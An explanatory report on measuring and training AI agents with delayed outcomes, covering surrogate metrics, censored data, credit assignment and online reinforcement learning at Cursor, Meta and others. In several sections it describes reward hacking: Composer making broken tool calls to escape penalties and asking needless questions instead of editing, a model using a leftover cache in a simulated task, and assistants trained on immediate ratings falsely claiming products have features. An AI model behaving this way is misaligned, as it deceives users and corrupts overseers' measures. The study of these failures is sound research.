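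Balepur and colleagues explain this by two effects that roughly cancel out, with better code making the second task easier and weaker understanding making it harder. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because a student who wrote an equally good game largely by hand was probably a better programmer. The researchers adjusted for scores on an earlier quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure that difference in skill.

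How the students used the agent may also matter. Those who approved its edits file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who sent another request without checking the last edit. But only six or seven students used each approach, and the first group had also done better on the earlier quiz. Students who described the change they wanted in programming terms scored 74%, while those who pasted in the task's requirements scored 65%, although the two groups had similar quiz scores.

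The students knew that they understood less and rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did, but they still preferred the agent for future work. One student said that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

The experiment compared the agent with a restricted chatbot, so it doesn't show how either compares with no AI. The students also had only about two hours to work on a small program, while professional engineers work on the same code for months and may learn how it works when they first have to repair it. Researchers could test this by asking engineers the same kind of questions several months after a merge and recording how long their repairs take.

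## Estimating slow outcomes before they arrive

Suppose the invented company sells yearly subscriptions and cares most about whether customers renew. A customer who talks to the agent soon after renewing won't decide again for almost a year, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model behind the agent. A careful one-year trial could therefore produce a reliable result about an agent the company no longer uses.

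The company can wait for the renewals anyway, keep a long-running comparison group, use a statistical model to interpret incomplete results, or predict renewals from early measures. Online platforms mostly predict long-term results from early measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 platforms agreed that their companies care most about long-term results but can't run ordinary experiments long enough to see them. Typical experiments last between three days and three months.

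### Long-running comparison groups

A long-running comparison group, or holdout, is a random group of customers who keep the old service for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Facebook once removed several quality checks, including one that demoted clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, so a one-month test would have favoured removing the checks, but after two years they were less active.

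According to Sigerson and colleagues, most of the experts thought such reversals were rare, except after changes to content quality, pricing, or how aggressively a game charges its players. But effects often change in size. A Pinterest feature raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year. The evidence on reversals is selective, because teams usually stop an experiment that is obviously going badly.

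A holdout has to be fairly large. The company would need about 8,400 customers in each group to reliably detect a change in the renewal rate from 70% to 72%, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. It would also have to run two services for a year and withhold the better one from some of its customers.

If the company updates its agent four times during that year, the holdout measures the combined effect of all the versions. This result can help the company decide whether to have an agent at all, but not whether to launch the next version. To evaluate one version, the company would have to keep some customers on it all year, and the model's supplier might retire the model before the year ends.

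### Cases with no outcome yet

Statisticians call an outcome "censored" when it has not had time to appear. Suppose 1,000 customers used the old agent more than a year ago, and 700 of them renewed. Another 1,000 used the new agent in the past three months. Only 250 of these have reached their renewal date, and 175 have renewed. If the company divides 175 by 1,000, it gets a renewal rate of 17.5% for the new agent, compared with 70% for the old one. But among customers who have reached their renewal date, the rate is 70% for both. Counting the rest as losses penalizes the newest version most, because its customers have had the least time to reach that date.

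The company can leave out the undecided customers here because their contracts set the renewal dates in advance. It can't do this when customers may act at any time. If the agent recommends an upgrade and the company leaves out everyone who hasn't bought it yet, the purchase rate will be 100%.

Advertisers have the same problem, because people may buy something up to a month after seeing an ad. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) adds a second model that predicts how long buyers take. If a customer has gone longer than that without buying, they probably won't buy. Before then, it is too early to tell.

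In a simple version of this approach, p is the share of customers who will eventually buy, and λ is the daily rate at which those buyers act. Then

P(no purchase after t days) = (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

The first term covers customers who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later. Suppose 40% of customers eventually buy the upgrade, after an average of 10 days, so λ is 0.1. After 5 days, 16% will have bought it, and after 30 days, 38%. An old agent with 30 days of data would therefore look more than twice as good as an identical new one with 5 days. Of the customers who haven't bought after 5 days, 29% still will, compared with 3% of those who haven't bought after 30 days.

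In data from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of purchases and similar actions came on the first day, and the rest were spread over a long period. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) points out that a system that waits 30 days for the later ones will make predictions from stale data.

A new agent can also change the delay. *Uplift Modeling with Delayed Feedback* gives the example of people who turn off an app's notifications sooner when they receive more of them. If a pushier agent halved the average delay to 5 days, 25% of customers would have bought the upgrade within 5 days instead of 16%, even if the eventual share were still 40%. The company therefore has to estimate the delay separately for each version of the agent.

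A company can't estimate the eventual effect of a very new version without further assumptions. Zheng and colleagues' proof that their method can recover this effect requires some customers whom the company has observed for longer than the longest delay. If purchases take up to a month, an agent launched last week has no such customers. The company would have to assume that their purchase delays follow the same pattern as before, or some other pattern that it can't yet check.

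### How the surrogate index works

If no renewals have come in at all, the company can only predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method that combines several early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction. For the company, it would work like this:

1. Use past customers, whose decisions are known, to learn h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]. Y is 1 if a customer renewed and 0 if not. S is the set of early measures, such as whether the agent resolved the case and how often the customer used the product in the following month. X is what the company knew beforehand, such as the customer's plan. The function h gives the average renewal rate among customers with the same S and X.
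2. Randomly assign new customers to the old or the new agent, and record their early measures.
3. Calculate h for every customer in the test, average it within each group, and subtract the old agent's average from the new agent's.

The difference equals the effect on renewals if three assumptions hold, which Athey and colleagues call unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability. Unconfoundedness means that only chance determines which agent a customer gets, which is true by design in a randomized test. Surrogacy means that the agent affects renewal only through the early measures, so among customers with the same early measures and background, those who had the new agent are just as likely to renew as those who had the old one. Comparability means that the relation between early measures and renewal is the same in the test as it was among past customers. The company can't yet check surrogacy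 or comparability because it doesn't know who in the test will renew.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants in a randomized trial for nine years. They set aside the long-term results and predicted them from the first six quarters, using a relationship estimated in three other parts of the state.

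| Estimate of the programme's effect on employment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual average over nine years | 6.4 |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | 6.1 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters | 11.7 |

The effect faded over time, so the early effect was almost twice as large as the long-term one. The index largely corrected for this, although its estimate from one quarter of data was just 1.1 points.

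The comparability assumption failed a statistical test even with six quarters of data. People in Riverside had somewhat lower long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early records. This need not distort the estimate much, since a difference that affects both groups equally cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. But the estimate still depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

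The test was also easier than the company's problem, because the first six quarters of employment are part of the nine-year average, whereas resolving a support case is not part of renewing a subscription.

### More resolved cases and fewer renewals

Suppose the company's only surrogate is whether a case is marked as resolved in the agent's records. In the past, 80% of customers with resolved cases renewed, compared with 60% of the others. A new agent raises the share of resolved cases from 50% to 60%, so the index predicts that renewals will rise from 70% to 72%. But the new agent raises that share by discouraging customers from asking again, and only 70% of customers with "resolved" cases now renew.

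| | Old agent | New agent, predicted | New agent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases counted as resolved | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Renewals after resolved cases | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Renewals after other cases | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All renewals | 70% | 72% | 66% |

The company expected its renewal rate to rise by two points, but it fell by four. If the resolved cases outside the extra 10% still led to renewal 80% of the time, only a fifth of the customers in that 10% could have renewed. More likely, the new agent also put off some customers whose problems the old agent would have solved.

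With 8,400 customers in each group, the prediction's 95% margin of error would be only about 0.3 points, because the index ignores everything that affects renewal except whether the case was resolved. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these narrow margins don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

A real improvement could also gain less than two points. Customers with resolved cases may renew more often partly because they had simpler problems or already liked the product more, and resolving a difficult customer's case won't change either. The predicted direction can even be wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use among people who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among people who were close to cancelling. Average use rises, but more people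 cancel. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

### Why a new agent can break the old relation

Resolved cases are especially likely to stop predicting renewals when a company introduces a new agent, because the agent influences how customers behave when a case closes. It may answer more curtly, make it harder to reach a person, or sound more certain than it should. Each of these changes can reduce follow-up questions without solving the customer's problem. A new model may also change many such behaviors at once, and the company's early measures may not cover them.

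Choosing versions by their resolution rate makes this worse. If a developer tries ten versions and launches the one with the most resolved cases, it may well choose a version that discourages customers. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a company notices that people active after 7 days are often active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update also relied on early measures, in this case ratings and return visits. Using the predicted outcome as a reward in training would be even more likely to break the relation between early measures and later outcomes.

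Using more surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which draws clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Clickbait inflates an index less if the index also includes time spent on the seller's website. The invented company could also measure whether the charges are correct after 30 days, which an agent can't improve by making customers give up.

Even a good set of surrogates may miss later effects, because customers keep using the agent after the company takes its early measurements. A customer who was satisfied in the first month may lose patience in the sixth. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a surrogate method for changes that stay in place. In two experiments, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with simpler approaches, but did not eliminate it.

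### Testing a surrogate on past experiments

The company can test its surrogate on old experiments whose final outcomes it knows. It predicts those outcomes from the early measures alone, then compares the predictions with what happened.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this approach at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of 200 experiments to predict the average effect over 63 days for 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full results about 95% of the time. Most versions had no significant effect either way, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The 95% also seems slightly too high. The study reports that about 79% of the full results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, which would limit agreement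 to 92.5%.

Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were significantly better over 63 days. Netflix would have missed 35% of the versions that were significantly better, but would not have launched any that were significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed improvements, and argue that the faster schedule would allow this.

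Netflix's index predicted a measure from that measure's first two weeks, an approach that Sigerson and colleagues say is often hard to improve on. A yearly renewal has no such early values. However, there is some evidence that early data can predict slow business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the estimates from a surrogate index after the first month were nearly the same as those from actual revenue over 18 months.

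A company should train its surrogate on older experiments and test it on newer ones. Shuffling the experiments would allow later ones to be used to predict earlier ones, and could hide a change in how the surrogate relates to the slow outcome. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. They trained their method on the oldest 50 experiments and predicted the next 50, then repeated this with larger training sets of up to 140.

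One method, tested on DoorDash's data, learns from the effects of whole experiments instead of from individual customers. To predict a new experiment's later effect, it uses only past experiments whose early effects followed a similar trend. This was substantially more accurate than predicting the long-term results of the experiment's two groups separately and subtracting. The method also doesn't require early and long-term results to be related in the same way in both groups, which they weren't in DoorDash's data.

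Few companies have nearly 200 finished experiments on their agents, and many of the experiments they do have will involve old models. According to Sigerson and colleagues, surrogates work well only among experiments of the same type, so a relation learned from experiments on notifications may be misleading for a ranking algorithm. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix chose a new early metric by checking it against 123 past tests that resembled the ones it planned to run. A support company could likewise give more weight to past experiments that changed the model than to those that changed the colour of its chat window.

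Chance can also make a useless surrogate look good. If one group happens to include more loyal customers, both its early use and its renewals will be higher. Across many experiments, this creates a correlation between the estimated early and late effects, even if the two agents in each experiment are identical. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's customers into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

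### Correcting a prediction as outcomes arrive

Some outcomes usually arrive before the decision is due, because customers join a test at different times. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared the surrogate index with methods that use these outcomes to correct the prediction. One of them, called PPI++, calculates

estimate = actual effect in known cases + λ × (predicted effect in all cases − predicted effect in known cases)

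Here λ is a weight that depends on how well the predictions match the known outcomes. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the known cases.

In the renewal example, suppose a fifth of the 8,400 customers in each group have reached their renewal date. The predicted effect is +2 points both for these customers and for all customers, so the term in brackets is zero. The actual effect for the customers who have reached their date is −4 points, so the estimate is −4 for any weight. Its margin of error is about 3 points either way, ten times as wide as the surrogate index's, but the company would learn that the new agent was probably losing customers.

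Chen found that a company that uses the index unless the two estimates clearly disagree would often miss the index's errors. In data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. Yet the two estimates clearly disagreed in just 11% of random splits of the data. Comparing them did reveal the problem in a dataset of 14 million users, but few companies can test an agent on that many people. Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis and the surrogate index only as a supplement.

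When purchases were rare in a sample of 30,000 users, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the right answer only 85% of the time. PPI++ also requires the customers with known outcomes to be a random sample of everyone in the test, but they are usually the ones who joined first. If the company updates the agent during the test, these early customers will have used its oldest version, so their renewals may be little help in judging the version the company is deciding whether to keep.

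## Training an agent on outcome signals

The hypothetical company has so far used outcomes only to judge its agent. It could also use them to improve the agent through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI used ratings to train GPT-4o. Each attempt is given a number, called a reward, and training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely.

An outcome signal is a record of something that happened after the agent stopped, such as whether a customer's problem stayed solved. Developers often instead take the reward from a grader as soon as the agent stops.

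### From a billing problem to a changed model

With its 30-day definition of a settled problem, the company would train its billing agent like this:

1. Record the episode. The company saves everything the agent received and did, the version of the model, and the probability the model gave to each action it took.
2. Wait 30 days.
3. Join the outcome to the episode. The company checks whether the problem is settled, matching its records by customer rather than by conversation.
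4. Turn the outcome into a reward, for example 1 for a settled problem and 0 for any other. The company could subtract something for a mistaken refund.
5. Assign credit among the agent's actions.
6. Update the model, test the new version and release it.

The open-source software in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* has separate components for receiving data, computing rewards and updating the model. The software can compute a reward immediately because users accept or reject the agent's work on the spot. The company would also need to store unfinished episodes for a month.

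About 66% of the company's billing problems get settled without the agent, so rewarding it for every settled problem may give it too much credit. This matters less in training than in evaluation, because training compares the agent's possible actions with each other. If 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones get settled on average, the company can subtract the average for each type from the reward. Settling an easy problem then earns 0.1, settling a hard one earns 0.5, and failing at an easy one earns −0.9. This makes the training updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The company would still need a randomized comparison to find out what the trained agent adds.

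### Which action gets the credit

The agent may take 40 actions to handle one problem, but the company gets only one outcome. Working out which actions were responsible for that outcome is called credit assignment, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as the main bottleneck in this kind of training.

The simplest rule gives every action in an episode the same credit. If the agent opens the wrong account, notices, and then successfully makes the correction in the right one, training on that success also makes opening the wrong account more likely. These errors in credit tend to average out over many episodes, since careless lookups should be more common in failures, but a company with few customers may never have enough episodes.

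Long episodes make it harder to learn from the final reward which actions were mistakes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes episodes in which its coding agent, Composer, produces hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the agent makes one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls, the final reward hardly changes. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and observes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. Cursor then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This works for mistakes that somebody can recognize at the time, but it can't identify which sentence made a customer leave three weeks later.

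Other methods compare several runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that credit for a whole episode is coarse, while comparisons of single steps are finer but noisier. Its method mixes the two at each step, depending on how low a probability the model assigned to the agent's response. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites important steps when it summarizes its work, and the training program compares the cited actions in successful and failed runs of the same task. The company can't repeat a real customer's case, so it would have to use this method in a simulation or compare customers with similar problems.

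### Learning from an older model's episodes

The delay causes a further problem, because the model may have changed by the time an outcome arrives. A common way to update a model, the policy gradient, uses the formula

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that follows, and J is the average reward. ∇ is the change in the model's internal settings that would raise a quantity fastest. The formula raises the probability of each action in proportion to its reward. It is valid only if the episodes come from the model that the company is updating.

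If the company released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, a 30-day-old episode would come from a model 144 versions old. The company could correct for this by weighting each episode by the new model's probability of taking the action divided by the old model's. If the old model offered a refund 20% of the time in a given situation and the new one would do so 40% of the time, each old episode with a refund would count twice.

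But for an agent, these weights multiply across actions. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 50 recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and one customer's lucky outcome could dominate the update. Developers can cap the weights, which makes the correction less exact but more stable. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube found that a live metric got 0.5% worse when the company loosened its cap.

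### Three sources of reward

A company that doesn't want to wait can predict the outcome or simulate it.

| Source of reward | Delay | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live outcomes | As long as the outcome takes, from seconds to months | Real users experience the agent's mistakes | Noise, and effects that the company does not record |
| A model that predicts outcomes from past records | Almost none once the model exists | Many past cases with known outcomes | The agent learns actions that the model overrates |
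| Simulated outcomes | Almost none | Building and running the simulation | Simulated people and systems differ from real ones |

Live outcomes come from real people, who adapt to the agent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what users ask next depends on the model's earlier answers. If an agent handles disputed charges badly, customers may stop asking it about them, and its average reward will rise because only easier requests remain. The company can detect this by calculating the reward separately for each kind of request.

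A company can also use the result of an A/B test as the reward. In *AgentX* (2026), AI agents change the code of a recommender system, and an A/B test with guardrail metrics determines whether each change stays. The test measures the effect of each change, but it produces one noisy result per experiment instead of one per user.

Predicted outcomes have the weakness of any surrogate, and training on them makes it worse.

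Simulated people can react unrealistically. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested AI models that played students with particular misconceptions. The models responded about the same whether or not the feedback addressed their misconception. A tutoring agent trained on such students would get little reward for working out what a student had misunderstood.

The agent may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, Composer's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment. In some of Cursor's simulated tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one case it recovered part of the code from a leftover cache file, a shortcut that wouldn't exist if a user asked for something new.

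### Cursor's training on its users' responses

Cursor first trained on live responses with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified example from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

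0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to only about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same number of requests, so the main benefit to programmers was fewer interruptions.

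*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs benchmarks to check that the new version isn't worse before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

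In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Cursor published no margins of error and did not say how long an edit had to stay to count. If the training was based on these same user responses, the test wasn't an independent check, a weakness it would share with OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o.

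Whether a programmer keeps an edit is closer to a downstream outcome than whether they accept it, because they have had some time to notice problems. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to capture most of the faults that appear in the months after a merge.

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward without serving users better:

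- Cursor originally discarded episodes that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it would probably fail, so that it never received the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

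The second case resembles Tab's reward for showing nothing. Tab should show nothing when it can't predict what the programmer wants. But a Composer user has asked for work, so an agent that avoids every difficult edit by asking questions is failing, even if each question sounds reasonable.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to detect, because users complain when they don't get what they need. This applies to failures that users can see. But a programmer who gets one unnecessary question may just answer it without complaining, and Cursor found that problem by monitoring how often the agent made edits.

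### Meta's ad-writing model

Meta has tested a reward based on predictions. Its AdLlama model, which is not an agent, rewrites advertisers' text, and the advertisers choose which versions to use. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model in two stages.

They first collected about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, and trained a reward model to predict which ad in each pair had the higher click-through rate, meaning clicks divided by views. They then trained AdLlama to maximize

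predicted performance − β × (difference from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The weights β and α discourage strange and overlong text, but the predicted performance kept rising after the text began to turn repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose a version from before this happened.

The reward model picked the better ad in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the reason may be noise in the click records. Each ad had at least 2,000 views, but if two ads with true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% had exactly 2,000 each, the worse one would come out ahead about 36% of the time.

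A weak predictor was still useful. In a ten-week A/B test in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers, those given AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those given a model that only imitated good ads. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The difference between the groups was 13% before the researchers adjusted for advertisers' earlier results and other characteristics.

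Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They trained the model only once, on old ads by human writers, so it never learned from the performance of its own text.

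### Sales, orders and return visits

A car maker's system waits for the customer to buy. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, describes a model that ranks potential customers so that salespeople know whom to contact first. It isn't an agent either, but its monthly training follows the company's procedure closely, including a 30-day wait. Its reward is

reward = order × 1/log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days/30)

where "order" is 1 if the person orders a car within 30 days and 0 otherwise. A buyer whom the model ranked first and who orders after three days earns it 0.9. One it ranked 1,000th who orders after 15 days earns about 0.05. Someone who orders on day 30 earns nothing, the same as someone who never orders.

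In a 160-day test in two Chinese provinces, salespeople using the retrained model got 4.7% more orders in one province and 8.7% more in the other than those using a fixed version. The 4.7% result is weak because, in a simple comparison of the totals (2,142 orders against 2,046), a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. In that province the retrained model was behind for roughly the first 70 days, so a two-month test would have favoured the fixed version.

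An order is much closer to what the company wants than a click, but the reward doesn't measure what caused the order. Zhang notes that people buy partly because a salesperson spent time on them. If the model ranks somebody highly, that person gets more attention and becomes more likely to buy, which seems to confirm the ranking. People who order quickly may also have bought without a call.

Other systems are trained on clicks but evaluated on orders. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao and learns from clicks every day. In a 30-day A/B test, the whole system raised orders by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. A separate test of the daily training lasted only ten days and measured engagement such as clicks, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the increase in orders.

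An experiment on Chai's app, where people chat with AI characters, shows how much the choice of signal can matter. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' behaviour but did not retrain the chatbot. The chatbot wrote several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

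| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had chosen by conversation length, it would have picked the version that did least for retention. Chai also assigned credit crudely, treating the last replies before a user left as bad even if the user left for an unrelated reason, such as making dinner. The company wanted retention, but retention isn't evidence that users were better off.

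These rewards differ in how much they leave out.

| System | Reward | Downstream outcome it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | The programmer accepts a suggestion | The code works |
| Cursor Composer | The user's response, usually within an hour | The code still works months later |
| Meta's AdLlama | Predicted clicks | People buy the product and are satisfied |
| SalesLoop | An order within 30 days | The customer buys because of the call |
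| Chai | The user keeps talking and accepts the reply | The user benefits from the conversation |

### Why early ratings reward false optimism

Many companies ask users for a rating as soon as a conversation ends. At that point the user can only guess how things will turn out, and the guess depends partly on what the agent said. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model trains on such ratings.

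In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. If the assistant says so, the customer leaves without buying anything. If it falsely says that two of them are 8K, the customer rates the assistant highly, buys one and discovers the truth at home. Because the customer gave the rating before discovering the truth, training on it makes the false claim more likely.

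In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate different quantities:

immediate rating ≈ E[U | what the customer believes after the conversation]

hindsight rating ≈ E[U | what the simulator predicts will happen]

When an agent is rated on the benefit a customer expects, it can raise its rating by changing the customer's beliefs, whether or not they are true. A simulator can instead play out the customer's decision and its result, which the evaluator sees before giving a rating. The simulator doesn't use the agent's claims to determine facts such as whether a television is 8K, so a false claim no longer helps.

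Liang and colleagues tested this with small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings used in training. The researchers scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature. If the product had the feature, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

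In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, though its simulations were less accurate.

They also prove that showing evaluators more of the future helps. If each period matters only γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees N periods, the rest can change a comparison by at most

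γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 per day, 30 days of hindsight reduces this limit by about 96%. The result is less useful for the company's yearly renewals, which come long after 30 days and may matter more than any earlier outcome.

### What shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants had to find a product with a certain feature. They asked the assistant about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

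| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two assistants by their first ratings would have seen almost no difference, even though one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

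The difference in utility is large, but the statistical tests treat the 200 participants as independent, even though they shared ten scenarios and the assistants' answers were written in advance. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight model did consistently better across the scenarios, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The participants also didn't spend their own money, and people may check a claim more carefully before buying a real television.

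The tasks were also unusually simple. Each purchase had one main requirement, and the simulator could look up whether the product met it. A simulator for billing problems would have to predict whether a particular customer would call again, and one for business advice would have to predict whether a shop's profits would rise. The method still needs replication with larger models, real purchases and agents that take many actions.

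Hindsight also doesn't protect against every error in the simulator. If the simulator overrates one brand of television, an agent can earn higher ratings by steering customers towards that brand, even if it makes no false claims.

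## Risks of training on delayed outcomes and ways to reduce them

The RLHS shopping experiment suggests that an agent has less to gain from making users falsely optimistic when its reward comes weeks later. But a delayed reward is noisy and also depends on events unrelated to the agent. The agent may also learn to increase its reward by changing its users rather than helping them.

### Noise and delay

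Suppose the invented company has its agent write to customers who have cancelled. One kind of reply leads 5% of them to renew within 30 days, and another leads 5.5% to do so. The company would need about 30,400 episodes with each kind of reply to detect this difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests.

Training needs less certainty because its updates only have to go in the right direction on average. But after 1,000 episodes with each of two replies, the worse reply will still have better results about 30% of the time, and training will then reinforce it. An agent makes many such choices, so it will learn to prefer the worse option in many of them.

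If an agent is updated weekly, a 30-day reward measures a version that is four updates old, and faults also take 30 days to show up. If an update leads the agent to promise refunds that never arrive, the company will release about four more versions before the first 30-day results are due, and each may make the same false promises.

*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes two common ways to cope with delay. A developer can give the learning program a fuller description of each situation, but the program then needs more data. Or the program can predict what it can't observe yet, but its errors may build up.

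### Credit for a competitor's price rise

Suppose an agent apologizes to 20% of customers one week and, after an update, to 60% the next. Apologies have no effect on renewals. But a competitor raises its prices at the start of the second week, and the renewal rate rises from 60% to 80%.

| Customers who renewed | Week 1 | Week 2 | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an apology | 60% (120 of 200) | 80% (480 of 600) | 75% (600 of 800) |
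| Without an apology | 60% (480 of 800) | 80% (320 of 400) | 67% (800 of 1,200) |

A program that pools the two weeks will credit apologies with eight percentage points that the competitor caused. The company can avoid this by comparing replies only within the same week and version. If the agent then chooses between the replies at random, outside events add noise but don't favour either reply.

Customers who write more often also influence training more. If the company trains on conversations, 100 customers who each have ten conversations count as much as 1,000 who have one each. If the frequent writers are experts who like long technical answers, the agent may learn to send such answers to beginners too.

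Both problems are harder to fix when one result covers many events. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) studies agents that get a single total for a whole task, but each task has a known beginning and end. A renewal may instead reflect ten conversations, a late invoice and a phone call to an employee. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) gives more weight to comparisons between steps that an agent took in similar contexts. This helps when the differences between contexts are recorded, but the company's records may not show which customers had already decided to leave.

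### Hidden incentives to change the users

A system that predicts which articles people will click can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can do either. A news site that recommends inflammatory articles, for example, may drive away moderate readers and keep those whose clicks are easy to predict. Systems that influence people aren't always harmful, and some, such as collision alarms, are meant to change how people behave.

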